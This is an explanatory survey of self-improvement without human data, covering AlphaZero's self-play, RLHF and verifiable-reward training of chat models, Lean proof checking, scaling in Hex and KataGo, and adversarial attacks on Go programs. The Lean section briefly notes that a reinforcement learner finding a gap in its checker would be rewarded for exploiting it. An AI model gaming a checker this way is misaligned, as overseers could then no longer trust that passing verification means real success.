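# Self-improvement without human data: from AlphaZero to language models and new mathematics

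## What does it mean for a system to improve without human data?

Most machine learning systems learn from material that people have made, such as labelled photographs, translated sentences, games between masters or the text of the web. In self-improvement without human data, the system instead produces its own experience and learns from the results. The standard example is AlphaZero, a program that the laboratory DeepMind introduced in late 2017. It learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, and it beat a world-champion program in each game. According to DeepMind (2018), training started from random play, with only the basic rules built in.

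Researchers have since tried to do something similar with large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and with programs that prove mathematical theorems. In their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) attribute this interest to the scarcity and expense of expert-made data, and to doubts about how a model can go far beyond people if people supply all of its training signal.

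Definitions of improvement without humans vary widely. Yang and colleagues define self-improvement as improvement without *continuous* human supervision, which allows teacher models and outside checking programs in the loop. A system can meet that definition and still depend on a large amount of human writing. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, which met a much stricter standard. It learned "without human data, guidance or domain knowledge beyond game rules".

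### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a score. Suppose a program is playing noughts and crosses with three empty squares left, A, B and C. A mark on C completes a line and wins, and a mark on A or B loses. The program has a *policy*, which gives every possible move a probability. Nothing in the program favours C at the start, so each square has a probability of one third. After each game the program receives a *reward*, the number that training is meant to increase. Here the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise.

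One simple learning rule gives each square a preference H, starting at 0, and makes the square's probability p proportional to e^H. After a game with reward R, where R̄ is the average of all earlier rewards (0 if there are none), the preferences change like this:

- for the square the program chose, H rises by (R − R̄)(1 − p);
- for each other square, H falls by (R − R̄)p.

Suppose the program tries C first and wins. The probabilities of A, B and C move from 33% each to about 21%, 21% and 58%. If it then tries A and loses, they become 7%, 19% and 74%. B has fallen from 33% to 19% even though the program has never tried it. In general, a learner that settles early on what has worked so far may never find out that something else works better, so it has to keep exploring.

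In a full game, the reward comes only at the end, perhaps a hundred moves after the mistake that decided the game. Many systems therefore learn a *value function*, an estimate of how likely the current position is to end in success. The learner also needs an opponent, and in *self-play* that opponent is a copy of the learner.

Nobody showed the program the winning square, but it could learn only because someone had written code that recognises three in a row and so provides a reward. A program that decides whether a result is right is called a *checker*. It may be the rules of a game, a tool that runs computer code against tests, or a proof assistant.

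### How a chat model learns

A language model usually begins with *pretraining*, in which engineers train a network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of human text. The resulting model continues text well but is poor at stopping in the right place. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model correctly supplied George W. Bush, but then went on to write about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. People wouldn't want a chatbot to keep going like this.

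Lambert divides the rest of the training into three kinds. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of good responses. Preference tuning moves it towards responses that people prefer. The third kind rewards it for responses that a checker can confirm.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form of preference tuning. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn OpenAI's pretrained GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for another 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning on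 31,000 prompts for which nobody had written or ranked responses, with the language model as the policy and the reward model's prediction as the reward. The contractors preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, kept this set-up and replaced the reward model with a checker. They named the method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. A short program compares the model's final answer with the known one, or tests whether a response obeys a checkable instruction. Training then maximises the average of

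v − β·KL

where v is 10 for a correct response and 0 for any other, KL measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those it started with, and β sets how heavily that drift counts.

This training runs without human feedback, since no person rates a response during it, but it still uses human data. The Tülu 3 team used 29,946 prompts, of which 7,473 were school-level word problems and 7,500 were competition problems, each stored with its correct answer. The rest were instructions paired with constraints that a program could test. The model that received the rewards was a Llama, already pretrained on text and tuned on both examples and preferences. "Without human feedback" is therefore a weaker claim than "without human data", because a method can remove feedback and keep every other kind of human data.

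### What a proof assistant checks

In mathematics the strictest checker is a proof assistant such as Lean, a language in which people or programs write definitions, statements and proofs so exactly that a core program, the kernel, can check every step. When the kernel accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement from the definitions and axioms in use. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats what the statement means as a separate question. Suppose someone wants to state that there are infinitely many primes, in the form "for every number n there is a prime larger than n", but leaves out "larger than n". The remaining statement is true for every n because 2 is prime, so Lean would correctly accept a proof of it. Lean also doesn't check whether a statement is worth proving, and accepts 1 + 1 = 2 as readily as a deep theorem. Even after the most thorough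 procedure in the Lean Language Reference, a user relies on the soundness of Lean's logic, on the code of the kernel and the surrounding tools, and on the absence of human error in the statement. The same document classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious code. That seems sensible where reinforcement learning is involved, since a learner that found a gap in the checker would be rewarded for using it.

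### Six kinds of human input

It helps to replace "human data" with a list of what people may have put into a system:

1. **Examples to imitate**, such as expert moves, written answers or finished proofs. The original AlphaGo learned from the moves of human experts as well as from self-play.
2. **Ratings or answer labels**: a person's preference between two responses, or the known answer to a problem.
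3. **The problems themselves.** A set of exercises is a human contribution even if nobody supplies the answers.
4. **The rules or the checker.**
5. **Pretraining text.**
6. **Design choices and tuning**: the shape of the network, the learning rate, the form of the reward, when to stop, which of several runs to keep.

Tuning is the easiest of these to overlook. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two randomly initialised networks, one writing small programs and the other learning to predict their output. Although the training included no natural text, the second network's predictions of real text improved steadily as the researchers used more computing power, so pretraining on human writing is not strictly necessary. But to choose settings such as the learning rate, they checked how well the network predicted samples of web text and DNA. They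 acknowledge this as a limited leak of real data into the process, though it is a much smaller input than pretraining on the web.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists all the domain knowledge that AlphaZero had. Comparable records for chat models are harder to find. Lambert and colleagues noted that in November 2024 none of the top 50 models on a public chatbot ranking had released its post-training data. The right-hand column below therefore combines the figures for InstructGPT and Tülu 3.

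| Human input | AlphaZero | An ordinary chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Examples to imitate | None | Demonstrations by contractors (about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT) |
| Ratings or answer labels | None | Rankings (33,000 prompts for InstructGPT) and known answers (about 15,000 problems for Tülu 3) |
| Problems | None beyond the game and its starting position | Prompts from users and contractors, and existing problem sets |
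| Rules or checker | The complete rules | Programs that match answers and test constraints |
| Pretraining text | None | A very large body of human text |
| Design and tuning | A network shaped like the board, scaled exploration noise, a cap on game length, settings carried over from Go | Choices at every stage, including which saved version of the model to release |

Most of the domain knowledge that Silver and colleagues list is the rules in some form. AlphaZero used them to look ahead, to recognise the end of a game, to score it as +1, 0 or −1, and to encode details such as castling. The remaining items are small. The designers matched the network to the grid of the board, scaled the random noise that makes the program explore to the typical number of legal moves, and set a maximum length for chess and shogi games, based on how long they usually last, after which the game was a draw. Apart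 from the noise, the main settings were the same for all three games. They came largely from AlphaGo Zero, which had been tuned on Go, and nobody retuned them for chess.

AlphaZero did have human input, including the rules of chess, but "no human data" is still a reasonable description of it for most purposes. The rules fit on a few pages, yet they determine the result of every possible game. During training, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself, and each one could be scored correctly without human labour. No comparable rules exist for scoring an essay or a piece of medical advice. Mathematics falls somewhere in between, because Lean can check any number of formal proofs, but someone or something has to supply the statements to prove.

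Whether AlphaZero is a guide to the rest of AI depends on three questions. The first is whether the improvement continues. A system that makes its own training data has no obvious point at which the data runs out, but its improvement might still level off, for instance because the problems it sets itself become too easy or too hard to learn from. The second is whether the analogy with games carries over to language models, which produce open-ended text, nearly always start from human writing, and do only some tasks where the results can be checked automatically. The third is whether this kind of training can produce new mathematics. Unlike a strong chess move, which only has to win the game, a new theorem has to be true and previously unknown, and it matters only if somebody cares about the answer.

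## How did AlphaZero learn without human games?

AlphaZero was the third in a series of four DeepMind programs, and each new program dropped something the previous one had needed. AlphaGo learned from human games of Go and then from self-play. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, AlphaZero dropped the parts that were specific to Go, and MuZero searched for moves without using the rules.

### What each program removed

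A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, and a game lasts about 150 moves. In chess, a player has about 35 legal moves, and a game lasts about 80. No computer can work through every continuation in either game. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) used two neural networks to reduce the search. A policy network picked out the moves worth examining, and a value network estimated who was winning, so the search could stop long before the end of the game.

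The team first trained the policy network to imitate people, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network learned to predict the human player's move 57% of the time. It then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's moves less likely. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the one that had only imitated people.

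Self-play also solved a shortage of data. When the team trained the value network on complete human games, it memorised who had won, and its error on new positions was about twice its error on the training set. The policy network therefore played 30 million games against itself, and the team took one position from each, which gave them far more independent positions than the server's 160,000 human games could have supplied. After the value network was trained on these positions, the two errors were almost equal.

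AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recalls that move 37 of the second game surprised the commentators, who almost all said that no human would play it. DeepMind's engineers used the network trained on human moves to estimate the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. People often cite the move as a sign of machine creativity. The program had begun by copying human games, but search and self-play were enough to lead it to a move that humans were very unlikely to play.

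AlphaGo Zero started from random play instead of human games. DeepMind also removed AlphaGo's hand-designed inputs and its rollouts, fast games that AlphaGo played to the end to help judge a position. According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but had started from human games.

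Master also kept the hand-designed inputs and the rollouts, so the second match doesn't show that human games do harm. The same paper has a cleaner comparison, between self-play and a network of the same design trained only to predict human moves. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did after three days of training (54% against 49%), but AlphaGo Zero had become the stronger player within its first 24 hours of training.

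AlphaZero removed what remained of the Go-specific design. AlphaGo Zero had turned each position into eight training examples by rotating and reflecting the board, which doesn't change how good a Go position is. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns only move forward, so AlphaZero didn't use it. AlphaZero also allowed for draws. DeepMind reported the results in a 2017 preprint by Silver and colleagues and in the final paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published in December 2018. The preprint's chess total below comes from the Chessprogramming wiki.

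| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million (2017); 140 million (2018) |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours (2017); 13 days (2018) |
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero |
| 2017 match, 100 games | 28 wins, 72 draws | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 60 wins, 40 losses |
| 2018 match | 155 wins, 6 losses in 1,000 games | 91.2% won | 61% won |

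In *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, a message to a computer Go mailing list, Yamashita (2019) asked whether one of the two sets of Go figures was a typing error. More likely they describe two training runs, since each set fits the learning speed in its own paper. The training times are short, but DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games, so nine hours of chess training amounts to about five years on one chip.

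The 2018 chess match is better evidence of AlphaZero's strength than the 2017 match. It had ten times as many games, and each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, instead of one minute per move. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. The method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, the shogi network cannot play Go well.

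AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the position after a move, list the legal replies, and recognise the end of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced a successor, MuZero, which replaced all three uses with a neural network that learned to predict what mattered for choosing a move. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games and outscored the previous best method on 42 of them. It still relied on the real game to determine which moves were legal in the current position and who had won at the end.

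### One network and a search

AlphaZero has one neural network, which takes a position s and returns a policy p and a value v. The value ranges from −1 to 1, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. The network starts with random weights, so both outputs are meaningless at first.

During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before every move. The procedure is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations a little at a time. One simulation goes like this:

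1. From the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score, then the reply with the highest score, and so on, until it reaches a position that is new to the tree.
2. The network evaluates this new position and returns p and v. If the game is over there, the rules supply the true result in place of v.
3. The program carries this value back along the path, reversing its sign at each step because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other. Every move on the path gets an updated average and one more visit.

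The score in step 1 balances what the search has found against what it has yet to try. For a move a in position s it is

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

- Q(s,a) is the average value of all the simulations that have gone through the move, or 0 if there are none.
- P(s,a) is the network's probability for the move.
- N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have taken the move, and N(s) is the total for all moves in that position.
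- c is a constant that sets how much exploration counts.

The term after the plus sign is a bonus for exploration. It starts out large for moves that the network gives a high probability, and shrinks each time the search tries the move. It also grows slowly as the search tries other moves, so even an unlikely move is eventually tried. In the original AlphaGo, c was 5. With that setting, an untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a bonus of 0.05 after 10,000 simulations and 0.5 after a million, which is enough to compete with good moves. A long search can therefore find a move like move 37 even though the policy network gives it a very low probability.

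In training, AlphaZero adds exploration noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search. When the simulations are finished, each move's share of the visits becomes its probability in a new set, π. AlphaZero then draws its training move at random according to π, which keeps the games varied. In matches, it plays the move with the most visits.

### A position with three moves

Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The numbers here are invented, c is 1, and for simplicity every simulation through a given move returns the same value. (In a real search the average shifts as the tree grows.)

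| Move | Network's probability | Value the search finds | Visits out of 20 | New target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | +0.1 | 4 | 20% |
| B | 30% | −0.3 | 1 | 5% |
| C | 20% | +0.5 | 15 | 75% |

The search begins with A, the most probable move. After four simulations it has tried A three times, B once and C not at all, and the scores are:

- A: 0.1 + 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.35
- B: −0.3 + 0.3 × 2/2 = 0.00
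- C: 0 + 0.2 × 2/1 = 0.40

The fifth simulation therefore goes to C, which turns out to be worth +0.5. C receives 15 of the 16 simulations from the fifth to the twentieth. Choosing moves at random in proportion to their visit counts would give an average value of 0.38 in this position, compared with 0.06 using the network's original probabilities.

The network underrated C when it evaluated the position before the move, but it evaluated the positions that followed more accurately. By looking ahead, AlphaZero could use those later evaluations to choose its move, without anyone having labelled C as the best one.

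### Training the network on its own search

AlphaZero plays both sides of the game in this way until it ends, and the rules then give the result z (+1, 0 or −1). Each position from the game becomes a training example made up of the position, the visit shares π and the result z as seen by the player to move. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

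The first term is the error in predicting the result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities p equal the visit shares π, so minimising it trains the policy to match the search. The last is a small penalty on large weights, scaled by k, which helps to prevent memorisation.

Suppose the network in the example had valued the position at 0.1 and AlphaZero went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second is 1.41, and would fall to 0.69 if the network learned to give exactly 20%, 5% and 75%. After training on many such examples, the network will tend to suggest C in similar positions without a search.

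AlphaZero's policy learns from a comparison of the available moves in each position, which provides much more information than a win or a loss alone. AlphaGo's self-play stage applied the final result to every move of the game, so a defeat made all of the loser's moves less likely, including the good ones. AlphaZero still uses the final result to train its value function.

### Why the cycle improves play

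The better network guides the next round of searches. Its policy directs the 800 simulations to more promising moves and its value function evaluates them more accurately, so the search produces better targets. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes the program as becoming its own teacher, with a small gain in strength with each cycle. The general method, called policy iteration, alternates between estimating how good the current policy is and using those estimates to find a better one.

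There is a mathematical reason to expect the visit shares to be an improvement. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) proves that they approximate the solution of an optimisation problem. In the notation of *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026), the solution is the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − (C/√N) · KL

where N is the number of simulations and C is the exploration constant. As in the RLVR objective, the KL term penalises drift, here away from the network's own probabilities. This penalty shrinks as the search gets longer, and the values Q count for more. For the three moves above, the exact solution is about 24%, 8% and 68%, which is close to the 20%, 5% and 75% that the search produced.

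Search made AlphaGo Zero much stronger, even after training. Its final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 with search. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Without search, the network was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui (3,144), which relied on a search running on 176 graphics processors. Training had evidently given the network much of the benefit of search.

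Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the role of search more directly on the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Networks that trained with more simulations per move improved faster. When they replaced the search-based training with a standard method that learns without search, the program learned more slowly and levelled off at a much lower score.

None of this guarantees improvement. If Q is badly wrong, the search will concentrate on a poor move, and training will then make the network favour that move. Game results correct such errors. Early in training, v is useless in most positions, but the outcomes of finished games are correct from the start, and simulations near the end of a game can reach actual wins and losses. The network can learn to evaluate late positions first, and searches from slightly earlier positions can then rely on those evaluations.

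### An opponent of equal strength

A beginner who played only against a world champion would lose every game. Under the simple learning rule in the previous section, the beginner would never change, because every reward would equal the average of the earlier ones. The same would happen to a beginner who always beat a weak opponent. Results carry the most information when either side might win, and a copy of the learner is an evenly matched opponent at every stage. The opponent improves as the learner does, so nobody has to design a sequence of harder exercises.

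Such a curriculum emerged in AlphaGo Zero's training games. After three hours it was greedily capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours its games showed the basics of territory, influence and keeping groups of stones alive. A game at 70 hours involved several simultaneous battles and ended in a half-point win. Human beginners learn ladders, which are long capturing sequences, early on, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training.

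To guard against getting worse, AlphaGo Zero let a new network generate training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 trial games against the current best network. AlphaZero dropped this test and always played with its latest network, yet separate training runs reached similar strength. Self-play may still leave some weaknesses undetected, because a copy of the learner may fail to exploit weaknesses it shares. This could limit how far self-play can go.

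### Five conditions

DeepMind later adapted the design to matrix multiplication in AlphaTensor and to olympiad mathematics in AlphaProof. Outside board games, however, a designer can't take for granted the conditions that made AlphaZero work:

1. An exact simulator. AlphaZero could find out the true consequence of any move, and do so cheaply. Its chess training took trillions of simulations, at a rough count. MuZero learned a substitute to use inside the search, but it still played its games in the real environment.
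2. An exact verdict at the end. The rules scored every finished game correctly, with no human judge and no learned estimate of what a judge would say.
3. Search that reliably beats the bare network. Without this, the visit shares would be no better than the policy that produced them, and training towards them would achieve nothing.
4. An opponent matched to the learner. Self-play kept the difficulty close to the level at which both winning and losing were possible.
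5. A limited set of moves, so that even random play sometimes wins. Go offers at most 362 choices per turn, and when two random players finish a game, one of them has won. The very first games therefore contained something to learn from.

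## Does self-play in games keep improving, or does it level off?

A program that learns by self-play can keep improving in three ways. Its rating against its own earlier versions can rise, its moves can get closer to perfect play, and it can become harder for every opponent to beat, including one trained to find its weaknesses. It can improve in one of these ways without improving in all of them. For example, Go programs far stronger than any professional have lost almost every game to an opponent that human amateurs can beat.

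### What a rating measures

The Elo system gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, that player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%, or ten wins for every loss. Only differences matter, so adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction.

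The Elo formula assumes that strength is transitive, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. Jones (2021) points out in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* that Elo ratings carry no information in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where this assumption fails. Suppose a learner starts by always playing rock. Training against a copy of itself teaches it to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version always beats the one before it, so rating each version only against its predecessor would show an endless rise, even though the fourth version is identical to the first.

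Perfect play sets a ceiling in games such as chess, Go and Hex, which have finitely many positions and no hidden information. In principle, someone could label every finished position as won, lost or drawn and then work backwards. A position is won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost one, and lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won one. A player who follows these labels can't be beaten over a pair of games with the colours switched, and further training couldn't improve on that. Chess and Go have far too many positions for this calculation, so nobody knows how far below the ceiling the best programs are.

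### Hex, where perfect play is known

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones chose Hex because its board size is easy to vary and its rules are simple enough to run very fast on a graphics card. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so he could measure his models against perfect play. He trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play about 700 million games. He set perfect play at an Elo of zero.

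Strength followed an S-shaped curve. At first, extra computation left a model no better than random play. Then its strength climbed steadily and finally levelled off. During the climb, the best models gained about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in training computation, so a model with twice its opponent's computation would win roughly two games in three. Going from 10 hours of training to 100 therefore brings the same gain as going from 1 hour to 10, which means each extra hour adds less throughout the climb.

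The best models matched MoHex, so they levelled off at perfect play. Reaching that level on the 9×9 board took a little under three hours on one graphics card. Each increase in board size, such as from 8×8 to 9×9, multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. If that factor held up to 19×19, the size of a Go board, perfect Hex would need about 280 million times as much computation as on 9×9, or roughly 100,000 years on the same card. That is a long extrapolation, and Hex is a different game from Go, but it suggests how a program could improve for years on a large board without getting near perfect play.

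Jones also measured how far training can replace search. On the 9×9 board, a program given ten times as much training needed only about one-fifteenth as much search per move to play equally well. He had expected search to be much more efficient than training. He explains search's relative efficiency by noting that it only has to improve play in the current position, whereas training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

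In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found a steady climb similar to Hex's in Connect Four and Pentago, both as training computation increased and as networks grew.

### Years of training in Go and chess

KataGo, written mainly by David Wu, is the strongest open-source Go program. It learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did, with some extra inputs and training targets specific to Go. The history that KataGo has published of a 157-day run in 2019–20 includes these ratings for its leading networks:

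| Day of training | Elo | Average gain per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 512 | |
| 38.5 | 1,293 | 25 |
| 117 | 1,687 | 5 |
| 145.5 | 1,690 | 0.1 |
| 157 | 1,919 | 20 |

By day 145 the run seemed to have reached its limit. The developers then lowered the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network, and the program gained 229 points in less than two weeks. They had also been experimenting with outside data since day 117, but they attribute the large gains to the lower learning rate. A plateau can therefore result from a badly chosen setting, which in this case people had to notice and change.

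A public KataGo run has continued from there since November 2020. By late 2026, volunteers' computers had contributed 106 million games, and the newest network was the strongest. Its developers caution that the ratings may be mildly inflated because the networks play only each other. In August 2026, after finding that transformers, the type of network used in language models, were stronger and more efficient, they began using them to generate the games.

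New network designs have also driven much of the progress in chess. *Transformer Progress* (2024), from the open-source AlphaZero-based program Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), reports that between December 2021 and February 2024 a switch to transformers adapted to chess raised the network's strength without search by 270 Elo, while using about 40% less computation per position. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related design that added more than 100 Elo to the full program and led to tournament victories over Stockfish. New releases of major chess engines rarely gain more than 50 Elo. These results show that self-play programs had room to improve, but they shouldn't be counted as self-improvement, because the gains came from researchers redesigning the network.

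Chess endgames allow a direct comparison with perfect play, because complete tables exist for positions with few pieces left. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) summarises a study by Haque and colleagues that compared Leela with such tables. More training and deeper search both increased the number of best moves it found. But some endgames with only five pieces were far too hard for the strongest network, even with a deep search.

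### How a weak player beat KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested the third kind of improvement by training an attacker to beat KataGo. The researchers used a version of AlphaZero's method in which the attacker played a frozen copy of KataGo instead of a copy of itself. The attacker's network started from random weights and trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. During search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, and the researchers moved it to stronger ones as it began to win.

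The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from such passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

A second attacker, trained against the repaired program, found a much more serious weakness. Training it took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 97% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran 10 million. Yet the attacker played badly enough to lose to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and learned to exploit the same weakness unaided. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone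 head start.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. The attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

Wu offered an explanation in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, an online post about the attack. KataGo's network at the time was convolutional, so each layer passed information only between neighbouring points. A natural way for such a network to count liberties is to add them up as messages travel along the group. This works if the group has ends, but in a ring the messages can go round repeatedly, so the network can count the same liberties two or three times. In many of the positions Wu examined, breaking the ring made the error disappear.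 He estimated that large, vulnerable rings arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so self-play did little to train the network to use a better method. He was a little over 70% confident that his explanation was broadly right.

The same discussion includes an objection to reading too much into the result. The attacker used a great deal of computation and could consult a frozen copy of KataGo as often as it liked, and a human champion might also lose under those conditions. But probably only another very strong player could exploit a champion's weaknesses, whereas this attack is simple enough for a person to learn and use.

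### How far the repairs held

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions that contained these rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 test games against a network that ran only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 simulations per move, using a slightly different ring.

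Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. One was an arms race of nine rounds, in which they alternately trained KataGo against the latest attacker and an attacker against the latest KataGo. The other replaced the convolutional network with a transformer trained from scratch by self-play. None of the three defences held. Newly trained attackers that used rings still won a large share of games against every program in this table, which includes two versions of KataGo with the developers' own repair:

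| Program | Simulations per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer result is evidence against the part of Wu's explanation that relies on convolution. The shortage of such positions in self-play remains a likely cause, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out a more general weakness of neural networks. The result also makes it unlikely that KataGo's move to transformers in 2026 fixed the problem by itself.

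In a later comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu explained why training on some rings doesn't protect against others. The rings vary in size, in what they enclose, in how many liberties each group has and in many other ways, so a small sample can't cover all the combinations. People handle the variations easily once they understand the idea, but the network seems to learn them more or less case by case.

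The repairs did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one newly trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 simulations per move but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any one known attack also took relatively little computation. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. Wang and colleagues think much more training of this kind could plausibly make exploiting KataGo require too much computation to be practical, though nobody has yet shown this.

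### Cycles and AlphaStar's league

KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, which is a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go contains cycles of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, each player uses its early moves as a code, placing its stones to spell out the number of its strategy. A fixed table then determines which player should win, and the other loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including an enormous cycle.

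Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are most common at middling levels of skill and rare near the top, which gives a game the shape of a spinning top. *JiangJun* (2023) found this pattern in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Wang and colleagues present the attacks on KataGo as a challenge to the idea, but KataGo may be near the top only relative to other known players and still be far from perfect play.

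One remedy for cycling is to keep training the learner against its earlier versions. In rock-paper-scissors, if some of them played rock, the learner has to remember how to beat it. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, a learner is guaranteed to progress if each new strategy must beat every member of a large enough stored population. The population has to be at least as large as the group of strategies that form the cycles, so a learner needs many opponents in games with many cycles.

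AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used this approach on a large scale. StarCraft players build armies in real time without seeing everything the opponent does, and many strategies have a counter-strategy. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes a league with three kinds of player:

- Main agents trained against themselves and all past players in the league.
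- Main exploiters trained only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters trained against all past players, to find weaknesses that the whole league shared.

From time to time, each learner added a frozen copy of itself to the league, so later agents still had to beat it. The main exploiters played much the same role as the attacker that beat KataGo, but here the main agents could learn from their defeats. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. However, it relied on human data. All three kinds of agent first learned to imitate human games, and the exploiters could return to that starting point whenever they added a copy to the league.

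Recent work has also looked for better tests than a program's rating against itself. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that played an online strategy game on a public ladder with 14,616 players and came first in all ten weekly standings while it was there. This is good evidence of strength because its opponents hadn't come from its own training run, but ordinary opponents may never find the kind of flaw that Wang and colleagues' attacker found.

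*GARIP* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which a new opponent trains against a frozen copy of the finished agent. The paper uses this test to evaluate a remedy for cycling, based on a running average of the learner, in Connect Four, Othello, Hex and a small version of shogi. The remedy made agents harder to exploit only in games where ordinary self-play cycled.

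## Where can new knowledge come from when no human data goes in?

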